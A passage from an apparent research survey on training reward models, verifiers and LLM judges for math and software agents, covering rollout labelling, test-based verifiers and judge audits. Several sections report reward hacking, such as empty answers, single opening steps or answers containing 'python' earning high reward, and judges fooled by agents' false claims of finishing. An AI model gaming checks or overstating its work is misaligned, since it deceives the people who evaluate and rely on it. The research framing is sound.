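The 32B model's labels were no better than a 1.5B model's. This makes sense if a stronger model fails less often after good steps but also recovers more often from bad ones. Xie and colleagues report that the gap to human labels remained when they drew more samples, as the formula predicts for bias.

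In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had looked at where such errors occur. They used ProcessBench, 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Four small models ran eight rollouts from each step, and the first step from which no rollout reached the correct answer counted as the predicted error. Each model also attempted every question 16 times from scratch. They call the share of correct answers the model's "self-confidence", although it measures how often the model succeeds, not how confident it is.

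Predictions that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the labelling model could rarely solve. With the stronger Qwen model, predictions that placed it too late were concentrated on questions the model solved easily, where it could repair the error. With Llama 3.1 8B, late predictions were spread more evenly. Overall, 51.8% of the Qwen model's labels and 56.2% of the Llama model's gave the wrong location for the first error. Ding and colleagues conclude that a labelling model should match the difficulty of the task, because errors are missed if it is too strong and correct steps are labelled as errors if it is too weak.

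### Removing recoveries and relabelling

Xie and colleagues correct the two biases separately. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, they give Qwen2.5 7B the step in question and everything after it, and use it to check whether the later text corrects a mistake in that step. If so, the rollout counts as a failure. In the 10101 example, a rollout that reaches 40 by going back and factoring 481 would no longer support the claim that 481 is prime. The filter has to catch every such recovery, because a single missed one leaves the hard label at 1.

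No similar filter works for good steps followed by failure, because a failed rollout contains no sign that the earlier step was good. To correct these labels, Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the filtered labels and use it to score the training steps. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, it replaces the label, so a good step labelled 0 but scored 0.8 gets the label 0.8. They then retrain the model on the new labels, repeating this three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

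This method relies on the model being right more often than the label when the two disagree. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that little noise remains after filtering, but about 31% of the filtered labels in their comparison still disagreed with the human labels. The method also risks reinforcing the model's confident mistakes, as does the self-labelling of Huang and colleagues.

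The method still worked well. The training data was 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, labelled with eight rollouts each. ProcessBench results are F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one. A 7B reward model scored 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 with filtered labels and 57.4 after relabelling. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 61.9.

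The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. When the reward model picked from eight answers by Qwen2.5 14B, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9% with both corrections. The original reward model did worse than a single greedy answer, which was right 72.7% of the time, and the corrected one barely beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which gave 75.8%. Agents usually cannot use such a vote, because two successful runs may leave different emails or files, which a program cannot match as easily as two numbers.

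### SCAN: cheaper labels from a 1.5B model

Ding and colleagues reduce both the errors and the compute needed by running rollouts on only some solutions. The labelling model first answers each question 64 or 128 times. If it usually gets a question right, its solutions with the right answer go into the training data without rollouts, with every step marked correct. They run rollouts only on wrong solutions to questions above a confidence threshold, using eight per step and stopping at the first step from which all eight fail. Accepting a correct ten-step solution without rollouts saves 80 of them.

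The labels are then softened near the predicted error, because the real one often lies a step or two earlier. If the predicted error is at step t* and a step t is at most two steps before it, the label is

min( V(t) / V(0), 1 )

where V(t) is the share of successful rollouts after step t and V(0) is the model's success rate on the whole question. Earlier steps keep hard labels. Suppose the model solves a question 75% of the time, three of eight rollouts succeed after step 4, and none succeed after step 5. Step 5 gets the label 0 and step 4 gets 0.375/0.75 = 0.5, whereas a hard label would have called step 4 correct. Dividing by V(0) also makes labels from different models comparable. A weaker model that solves the question half the time and succeeds in two of eight rollouts gives step 4 the same 0.5.

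On ProcessBench, these steps cut the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the 7B Qwen model. Part of this improvement presumably comes from leaving out questions the model cannot label well.

A 1.5B mathematics model produced the main dataset of 101,000 examples in 174 GPU hours. Ding and colleagues report that this used 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. A 7B reward model trained on this data scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human step labels. Adding 97,000 examples from a 3B and a 7B labelling model raised the score to 59.1 and brought the total to 374.5 GPU hours.

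The reward model trained on the larger dataset is weaker on difficult problems than the average suggests. On the olympiad questions in ProcessBench, it accepted only 47.8% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. In a separate check of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical mistakes and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a wrong step in a solution that ends with the right answer.

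Combining rollout labels with labels from a second source can improve a reward model. One trained on 100,000 examples scored 60.8 when its rollout labels were combined with the verdicts of QwQ-32B, against 52.5 without the denoising. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports that keeping only labels on which different sources agree can make automatic step labels more reliable. Using QwQ-32B does mean relying on a fairly large model for labels again, though an open one.

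### A training signal without labels or outcomes

All these corrections need a known final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without one. They took their training signal from the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5 14B, assigns to marks written after each step.

To score a guess about where a solution's first error is, the method writes a plus sign after every step before the error and a minus sign after the error. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities for those signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the three steps of a solution. An error at step 3 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. This is the best guess, since an error at step 2 has a probability of 0.18, an error at step 1 has 0.10, and no error has 0.22.

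So far, this is a prompted judge. Gadetsky and colleagues also score about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. The reward model, a copy of the same 14B model with a small trainable addition, proposes an error position for each solution. Reinforcement learning then trains it to propose sets of positions with high joint scores. The reward model could score well by giving every solution the same label, since a repeated pattern is easy to predict. The method therefore penalises batches in which more than about three quarters of the solutions are marked wrong at the first step or entirely correct.

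The training solutions came from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, with the human labels removed. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the same model trained on the human labels. Once trained, the reward model reads each solution separately.

| Label source for the reward model | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected rollouts (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 |
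| Rollouts with filtering and relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4 |
| Rollouts by a 1.5B model (SCAN) | 56.8 |
| Rollouts by three small models (SCAN) | 59.1 |
| Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Neither labels nor outcomes (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 48.4 |

The unsupervised model has 14 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Still, it improved on the 14B model it started from, which averaged 37.2 when prompted to judge one solution at a time.

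At picking the best of eight answers, Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised model was about as accurate as supervised ones (60.1% against 60.0% to 60.8%). These scores are weak evidence of label quality, though, because the Math-Shepherd reward model reached 60.4% despite scoring only about 31 on ProcessBench. The unsupervised model was more clearly useful when a 1B Llama model generated the answers. In a tree search with a budget of 256 answers, it beat majority voting by 6.9 points.

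### Reinforcement learning on the unsupervised score

Gadetsky and colleagues also used their reward model to train three Qwen models to solve mathematics problems. A 1.5B model trained only on the reward model's scores averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when it was trained using a program that checked final answers. For a 7B mathematics model, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%. Neither model showed signs of exploiting the reward.

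The reward model trained on human labels was much easier to exploit. Training the 7B mathematics model with it collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Models learned to give empty or nearly empty answers, which received a reward of about 0.65. This is surprising because the human labels were better. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained another reward model with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised reward model. The empty answers disappeared, so the pattern of the labels seems to matter more here than the training method.

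The unsupervised reward could also be exploited. After about 100 iterations, a general 7B model began writing one correct opening step and stopping. For a question about a parabola, it wrote that it would start by using the two given points, and received a reward of 0.98. An agent could similarly open the right product page and end the run. Rewarding correct steps does not by itself require the agent to finish the task, which is a reason to also check the outcome. In these experiments, though, adding answer checks on 10% of the data did not reliably prevent or delay the problem.

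### Which parts carry over to agents

None of the three correction or unsupervised methods has results on agent tasks. Xi and colleagues ran the most relevant test, comparing hard labels from 16 rollouts with labels from complete runs on two agent tasks and on mathematics. With 64 attempts to choose from, the rollout labels did worse by 2.0 points in WebShop and 1.3 in the grid world BabyAI, but by 9.7 points in mathematics. Hard rollout labels may therefore do less damage in agent tasks. However, the agent tasks were short, and both kinds of label measure the agent's chance of success, so the comparison does not isolate the bias.

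*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human step labels for 1,000 runs by agents that use tools. Depending on the benchmark, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were right. SCAN's shortcut of marking every step in a successful run as correct would therefore mislabel a moderate share of those steps, while marking every step in a failed run as wrong would mislabel a far larger share. Fan and colleagues did not test rollout labels.

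The bias against good steps should also affect agents, since an agent can choose the right product and still fail at checkout. Dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the start should help here too. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time both from the first page and after a click, the click has not lowered its chance of success and gets a label of 1. But 64 attempts at a 20-step task take up to 1,280 actions in a working environment, so this correction requires more resources than it does in mathematics.

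Recoveries are more complicated, because treating every use of the back button as proof of an earlier mistake would penalize useful exploration. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators a neutral label for reasonable steps that make little progress, and a filter for agent runs would probably need one too.

An agent cannot recover from an irreversible mistake, such as emailing the wrong customer. Whether rollouts label that step correctly depends on whether the outcome check covers side effects. If it covers sent mail, every rollout fails and the step correctly gets a label of 0. If it only covers whether a meeting is in the calendar, the rollouts can all succeed, and running more of them will not reveal the mistake.

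Randomness in the environment can also bias the labels. Suppose that a shop's product page times out one time in ten, and the agent clicks the right product but gets an error page. If the developer saves that state and runs every rollout from it, they all start from the error page. Averaging the rollouts helps only if the developer repeats the click as well. The progress measure of Xi and colleagues has the same problem, because its derivation assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. On an unreliable site, a good click followed by a time-out would count as lost progress.

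Some methods avoid rollouts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a reward model write a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but rewards it only when the overall verdict is right, so it still needs outcomes. For conversations with real users, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) has a judge evaluate each partial conversation instead, although this makes the labels noisier.

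The unsupervised method of Gadetsky and colleagues needs only recorded runs, so it can be used even when actions are irreversible or there is no outcome check. It still relies on a model's judgment, though, and open models often misjudge agent steps. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human label on 54.4% of steps and the best open model on 68.5%, compared with 81.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both the best open model and Gemini tended to label too many steps correct. Joint scoring also has to fit several runs into one text. Gadetsky and colleagues could fit about 80 short mathematical steps, fewer than the 121 steps in a typical desktop recording from AgentHorizon.

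## 2025 to 2026: labels from programs that check the result

Rollout labels depend on a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, and the same program can label whole runs directly. For software tasks, such a program often already exists, because programmers write tests for their code.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) gives an example from the Python web library aiohttp. Registering a route called "test.test:test" raised an error, although the library's rules allow names with both dots and colons. A test that registers this route fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. A program applies the agent's patch (its edits to the code), runs this test along with older tests for behaviour that should stay the same, and labels the agent's run a success only if they all pass. The label does not depend on how the agent found the fix or what it wrote about the fix.

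### SWE-Gym: developers' tests as labels

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Each task has a real bug report or request from the code-sharing site GitHub, a copy of the project from that time, and the developers' own tests. People had already written the tasks and tests for other purposes, so the researchers didn't have to. Most of the researchers' effort went into getting old versions of the code to run, which took about 200 hours of manual work, or five minutes per task.

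After that, labelling a run only required running the tests. Pan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter verifier, their word for a reward model, on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successes. The verifier reads a trajectory and answers yes or no, and its score is

r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability it gives to each answer.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, the agent solved 20.6% with one attempt, 29.8% when the verifier picked from eight attempts and 32.0% when it picked from sixteen. At least one of the sixteen attempts was correct on 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

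No model decided the labels, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a third of the successful runs, and a 32B agent trained on their successes produced the rest. When Pan and colleagues trained a verifier only on the GPT and Claude runs, best-of-eight levelled off at around 22%, compared with 27% for a mixture that included the agent's own runs. A verifier apparently needs training examples of the kinds of mistakes made by the agent it judges.

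### R2E-Gym: tasks and tests without issue writers

Developers write issues for only some of the changes they make, which limits the number of tasks, so Jain and colleagues started from the changes instead. A language model read each change and the output of tests that failed before it and passed after it, then wrote an issue that described the bug without revealing the fix. If a change had no such tests, a model that could see the correct patch wrote them. This produced 8,135 tasks, although getting the old code to run was still partly manual. Agents trained on 400 runs with model-written issues solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for agents trained with real issues.

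The verifier had 14 billion parameters and was trained on 5,700 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 32B agent. The agent's success rate was 34.4% with one attempt and 42.8% when the verifier picked one of 26 attempts.

Jain and colleagues also tried picking a patch by running tests. The tests that produced the training labels are not available for a new issue, so another 32B model wrote new ones, ten to a script. A program discarded patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did, then ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed. This gave 43.7%, about the same as the verifier.

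The two methods worked much better together, reaching 51.0%. The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest verifier scores, then adds each patch's verifier score to the number of new tests it passes. The score is between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of new tests. The projects' existing tests alone raised the result from the verifier's 43% or so to 47.4%, which is more than half of the total improvement.

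Training on test results did not ensure that the verifier learned to check the code. In one failed run that the verifier accepted, its attention was highest on passages where the agent claimed to have reproduced the bug and fixed it. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's reasoning. Their own comparison only partly supports this, because removing the reasoning lowered the result only from 42.8% to 41.4%. Removing the actions and observations too, leaving only the patch, lowered it to 37.6%. The observations include output from commands the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence.

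### Larger verifiers

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The training data are attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 at tasks from several collections, including SWE-Gym, with labels from tests. In *SWE-World* (2026), a verifier with 32 billion parameters predicts the report that a test run would produce and bases its verdict on that prediction.

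| Verifier | Size | One attempt | Verifier's pick | Attempts to pick from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 32B | 20.6% | 32.0% | 16 |
| R2E-Gym | 14B | 34.4% | 42.8% | 26 |
| SWE-RM, smaller agent | 30B | 51.6% | 62.0% | 32 |
| SWE-RM, larger agent | 30B | 67.0% | 74.6% | 32 |
| SWE-World | 32B | 55.0% | 68.2% | 8 |

All the results are on SWE-bench Verified, but the gains are not directly comparable because the agents differ. SWE-World had the largest gain, 13.2 points, with the fewest attempts, which makes it the strongest 2026 successor by this measure. On the same attempts, R2E-Gym's verifier reached only 59.4%. It is unclear whether SWE-World would also beat SWE-RM, because the two selected from different agents' runs.

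Older verifiers can make a newer agent's results worse. When Shum and colleagues used SWE-Gym's verifier to pick from 32 attempts by each of their two agents, the agents scored 51.2% and 65.4%, both lower than with a single attempt. This may be partly because the runs were too long. Most earlier verifiers could process about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the larger agent's runs fit within that limit. In Shum and colleagues' own experiments, extending the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the score from 67.4% to 74.4%.

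They also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than 5,000 training trajectories, picking from more attempts could lower the success rate. Results improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and changed little from there to 100,000. That is far more than the 2,636 in SWE-Gym, and it is practical only because a program labels the data.

### CORE: a 3B model writes the checks

Phone apps and websites do not come with tests for each thing a user might ask for. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, had a small coding model write such checks from recordings of successful runs:

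1. A template turns each recorded action into a sentence, such as "Click the link 'Add to Wish List'".
2. The agent's own 7B model reads the sentences and picks the key steps, the ones that matter for the goal.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B writes a short Python function for each key step, using a fixed set of ready-made commands.
4. A program runs the function on the successful recording. If the function does not accept it, the model tries again, up to five times in total.

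In one task, the user wants a navy blue blanket on their wish list. The function first checks that the agent clicked the right link, then that the blanket is on the list.

Within five tries, the 3B model wrote a function that accepted the recording for about 92% of key steps on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and for all of them on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. Between 81% and 99% worked on the first try. These rates show that small models can write code that runs and recognises a correct example, but they don't measure whether the functions reject wrong runs, because a function that always returned "true" would also pass.

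Wang and colleagues report the closest thing to an error rate, a precision of 0.80 to 1.00 for the choice of key steps. They seem to have measured it against the benchmarks' pass/fail results. If so, up to a fifth of the runs that the functions accepted had failed.

GPT-4V produced the 150 successful recordings for VisualWebArena, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B produced the 22 for AndroidWorld. The benchmarks' checkers identified which runs had succeeded. CORE therefore still needs a frontier model for VisualWebArena and human-written checkers for both benchmarks.

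The functions then labelled new runs by the agent. Runs that passed every check went into the agent's training data. If a run passed only some checks but the benchmark counted it as a success, the 3B model wrote functions for that alternative route. If a run failed every check, the agent's model wrote a new goal that matched what the agent had done, as in goal relabelling.

After imitating the recordings alone, a 7B agent had a success rate of 8.2% on VisualWebArena and 2.6% on AndroidWorld. After three rounds, these rates had risen to 11.8% and 14.2%. On the 35 AndroidWorld tasks set aside for testing, the agent went from solving one (2.9%) to solving five (14.3%). Some of these tasks may not have been new to the agent, because in the published procedure it attempts the whole benchmark after each round, and the tasks it solves join the training pool.

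Less than half of the improvement came from the generated functions. When Wang and colleagues trained the agent with only the benchmark's own success signal, it reached 10.1% on VisualWebArena and 9.5% on AndroidWorld, compared with 10.8% and 10.3% for CORE after one round. The difference on AndroidWorld is one task. The functions would be more valuable in software without a checker, but there CORE would lack the signal it uses to pick recordings and accept new routes.

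### Why train a reward model if a program can check?

CORE trains an agent but no reward model, and a developer with a reliable checker may not need one. The simplest reason to train a reward model anyway is that the checker is often missing once the agent is deployed. For example, a developer choosing among eight candidate patches for a new bug does not have the tests that somebody will write after fixing it. SWE-Gym's verifier needs tests only during training and can then score runs on issues that have none.

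Some code also cannot be run, for example because an old project depends on software that is no longer available. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a 9B verifier for this case. It compares the agent's patch with the developers' fix, writes two to four questions about what a correct patch must do, and searches the code for answers without running it. A larger "teacher" model wrote example investigations for training, and Zeng and colleagues kept those whose verdict matched the test results. The examples covered 3,700 issues.

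On SWE-bench Verified, this verifier scored a correct patch above an incorrect one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 prompted as a judge and 66.7% for the best of four earlier trained verifiers. Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with SWE-RM or SWE-World. The verifier needs the developers' fix, so it is useful for training agents on issues that have already been fixed but cannot pick a patch for a new one.

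Zeng and colleagues used the verifier to filter an agent's training runs and then as the reward in reinforcement learning:

| Agent (9B) | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| After training on filtered runs | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the verifier | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

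The final scores with the verifier are close to those with real tests, but filtering had already produced much of the improvement. In the reinforcement learning stage alone, the verifier added 1.4 points on Verified and 2.3 on Multilingual, while real tests added 1.8 and 3.6. The verifier therefore gave about two thirds to three quarters of the gain from real tests, without running the projects' tests. On Pro, the hardest of the three benchmarks, neither reward made much difference.

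A learned score can also be useful alongside tests, because tests don't distinguish a nearly correct patch from nonsense. Shum and colleagues added their verifier's score, between 0 and 1, to a base reward of 1 if the tests passed, 0 if they failed and −0.5 if the agent never finished. A failed patch that scores 0.8 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.1, but a lower reward than any patch that passes. An agent trained with this combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With the verifier alone, the agent learned faster at first but later fell behind.

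Using a verifier as a training reward requires scores that are accurate for all runs, not just the best one. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-n by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used these as rewards, training with one steadily improved the agent, but training with the other collapsed. The latter verifier often gave high scores to failed runs and low scores to successful ones. Best-of-n results, which most papers in this field report, are therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model is safe to use for training.

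### Envs-FORGE: training on tests alone

In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without a reward model. They started from 100 command-line tasks and had a language model rewrite each as a new task, with its own instruction, files, solution and tests. They kept a new task only if its solution passed its tests. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with the test results as the only reward.

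Such a reward teaches the agent nothing from a task on which its attempts all pass or all fail. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how often the current agent solved each original task, and chose whether to make the new version harder, easier or just different. They gave each option the score

F = exp( −(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²) )

where p is the predicted success rate on the new task. The score is highest when the agent should succeed half the time. For a task that the agent always solves, a harder version has a predicted success rate of 0.75 and a score of 0.46, whereas a merely different version keeps a rate of 1 and scores 0.04. The predictions are fixed guesses, such as 25 points less for a harder version, and not measurements of the new tasks.

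With 100 new tasks, a 35B agent improved from 40.0% to 49.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. A simpler recipe that only made tasks deeper or broader reached 46.8% and 75.8%, so most of the gain came simply from having new tasks with tests. Writing the tasks took 2.9 million tokens, which would cost about $3 at $1 per million.

These results suggest that developers do not need a learned reward model to train an agent on tasks that a model can generate and a program can check. But without one, training produces only a better agent, and the developer has no way to score its work on tasks that lack tests.

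### How automatic checks go wrong

A solution can pass the tests written with it even when neither matches the instruction. For example, the model might write a task about "the last seven days" but treat this as the last calendar week in both the solution and the tests. The task would enter the training set, and an agent that followed the instruction would fail the tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that test their own patches, where an agent that misreads the issue can write both a wrong patch and a test that accepts it.

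Jain and colleagues measured how often model-written tests for new issues were useful. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Many did not reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct patch. They also counted "toxic" tests, which every correct patch fails and at least one incorrect patch passes. These were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues. The figures apply to tests used to choose between patches, not to the tests used to label the training data.

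Benchmark checkers written by people are also sometimes wrong. One AndroidWorld task involves black garlic recipes in a cooking app that has none, so the agent should report that the task is impossible. The benchmark's checker examines only the end result, and Wang and colleagues show that it passed an agent that declared the task impossible without taking the necessary steps. They don't give a rate for such errors. Sun and colleagues also found disagreements between judges and human-written checkers.

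CORE's functions catch this mistake because they require the agent to open the app and search for the recipe. But checking steps is more likely to reject valid work, such as a run in which the agent scrolls through the whole list instead of searching, so CORE adds new routes as it finds them. On AndroidWorld, the average number of accepted routes per task grew from 1.0 to 3.8 over three rounds with one of the two agents.

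Tests from real software projects are also often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, according to Shum and colleagues. A test might require the exact error message that the developer happened to choose. When selecting a smaller set of easier tasks, Pan and colleagues left out those whose tests focus on error messages.

During reinforcement learning, an agent can also learn to pass the check without doing the work. Egashira and colleagues' models did this when the check accepted any answer containing "python". An agent rewarded for the black garlic run could learn to give up on recipe searches without looking. A reward model trained on the same labels may have the same flaw, because it learns to give high scores to whatever the check accepts.

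The way a developer combines test results with verifier scores also matters. In the reward that Shum and colleagues used, a wrong patch that passes the tests always earns at least 1, so a low verifier score cannot cancel the credit for passing a weak test. Jain and colleagues instead removed patches with low verifier scores before counting test passes, which raised their result from 49.8% to 51.0%. They attribute the gain to removing bad patches that could have ranked highly because of toxic tests.

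## July 2026: judges checked against human labels, and what a verdict costs

Most computer tasks come with no tests, so developers often ask a model to read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Measuring how often such a judge is right requires people to label the same runs by hand. OSReward, by Sun and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tested 27 judges on runs from websites, desktop computers and phones, then trained small judges without any new human labels.

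### Earlier audits

Lù and colleagues had tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by web agents. Of the runs that the most precise judge accepted, only 69.8% had succeeded, so a filter using it would keep about three failures for every seven successes. The benchmarks' own checking programs were right about 83.8% of the runs they accepted but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. For example, a program may reject a run in which the agent finds a different listing that also fits the request.

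*CUARewardBench* (2025) tested seven open models on 272 desktop runs. The best one, GLM-4.5V, was right 82.0% of the time. The paper also combined three verdicts, two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts and one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and labelled a run only if all three agreed. Of the runs accepted, 89.8% had succeeded, and of those rejected, 93.3% had failed, but about a third of the runs got no label. A majority vote of the same three verdicts labelled every run but was right 83.1% of the time, only slightly better than GLM-4.5V alone.

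The human labels in these audits also contain mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. With 30 runs, the true error rate could be from about 12% to 46%, but some of the errors counted against judges are probably annotators' mistakes.

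### How people labelled OSReward

Sun and colleagues collected new runs. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators checked them and kept about 800. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempted these on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, taking up to 100 steps per attempt. A program then removed runs with technical problems, leaving 1,128.

Three graduate students labelled each run independently. They looked at every screenshot, thought and action, and had to write down the reason for their verdict. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers discussed each of the others until they reached a decision. The reviewers also threw out 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed or remembered it without checking it in the environment.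 The judges' prompt included the same rule.

Sun and colleagues also made a hard set of 284 runs, 70% of them failures, mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed. While choosing the set, the senior reviewers re-examined 373 runs and corrected 18 labels, so nearly 5% of the labels on these difficult runs had been wrong even after three readings.

### The shared mistake

Each judge received the instruction, the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots. The table shows seven of the 27 judges.

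| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
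| Qwen3-VL 8B | 77.1% | 99.8% | 59.9% | 36.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

The small open models accepted almost every run. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL 30B caught 3 of 198 failures, and its accuracy was about that of a judge that accepts every run. Size alone does not fix this, because the 235-billion-parameter model of the same family was right 74.0% of the time, less often than the 8-billion-parameter one. Even Claude Opus 4.8 scored no higher on the hard set than a judge that rejects every run, though it did recognise 69.8% of the successes.

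In about two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run in which the agent had not finished the task. This was the most common mistake for every judge. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one overall, and by two to one for the strongest judges. In one wrongly accepted run, the task required the command "git status", which never appears in the terminal, but judges accepted the run because of the agent's account of its work. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source data on the screen was clearly not zero.

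Judges often accept failed runs, but some err in the other direction. GPT-5.2 caught more failures than any other judge in the table and rejected more than a quarter of the successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with six judging methods on 931 human-labelled phone runs, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Among the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong, 71 of 78 were accepted failures with Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but 30 of 48 were rejected successes with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was one of the lenient judges in OSReward, so the direction of the errors seems to depend on the tasks and the prompt as well as the model.

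In some settings, a judge can also avoid the problem almost entirely. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge that scores runs in 16 applications and keeps those above a threshold as training data. Three annotators rechecked 480 accepted runs without seeing the scores and found 475 full successes, five partial successes and no outright failures. Of 480 rejected runs, 25 had fully succeeded.

### Text and screenshots

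Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to see what the verdicts depend on. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing the last three screenshots instead of the last five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Changes to the screenshots flipped 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than the 6% to 9% that flipped when the same judge evaluated the same run twice with some randomness in its output.

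They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's text than on the screen, which is why they miss confident false claims. The judges' results on the hard set fit this explanation. Failures in which the agent misread the screen were much harder to catch than planning failures, which show up in the text.

The input experiments are less conclusive. The text includes the agent's actions, which are legitimate evidence. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which suggests that the agent's claims did not mainly mislead the judges. All the versions kept at least one screenshot, so the results show that additional screenshots add little on average, but a judge may still need the last one.

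Screenshots mattered more on phones, where Wang and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model, by showing the judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last. In a separate test, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots improved GPT-5-mini's score by 1.6 points but did not help Qwen2.5-VL 72B. One of GPT-5-mini's typical mistakes was to judge mainly by the final screen and miss that the agent had completed the task earlier.

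### Why a vote adds little

In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. Three judges that were each right 89.5% of the time would reach about 97% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent, but the judges in OSReward tended to fail on the same runs. Still, at least one judge gave the right verdict in 99% of the runs, so the difficulty is knowing which judge to believe on each run.

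Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones, adding 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### OS-Shepherd: labels that strong judges agree on

Unlike a benchmark, which needs a verdict on every run, a training set can leave out the doubtful ones. Sun and colleagues left them out when they built the training data for their reward models, called OS-Shepherd. They gathered trajectories from their own environments and from public collections, and several strong judges produced 321,631 verdicts on them, using varying numbers of screenshots. They kept a trajectory only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

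About 70,000 trajectories passed, or 85% of the total. Many appear twice, once with a plain verdict and once with added ratings of how efficient the agent was and whether it did anything the user had not asked for. This gives about 97,000 training examples, 59% of them successes.

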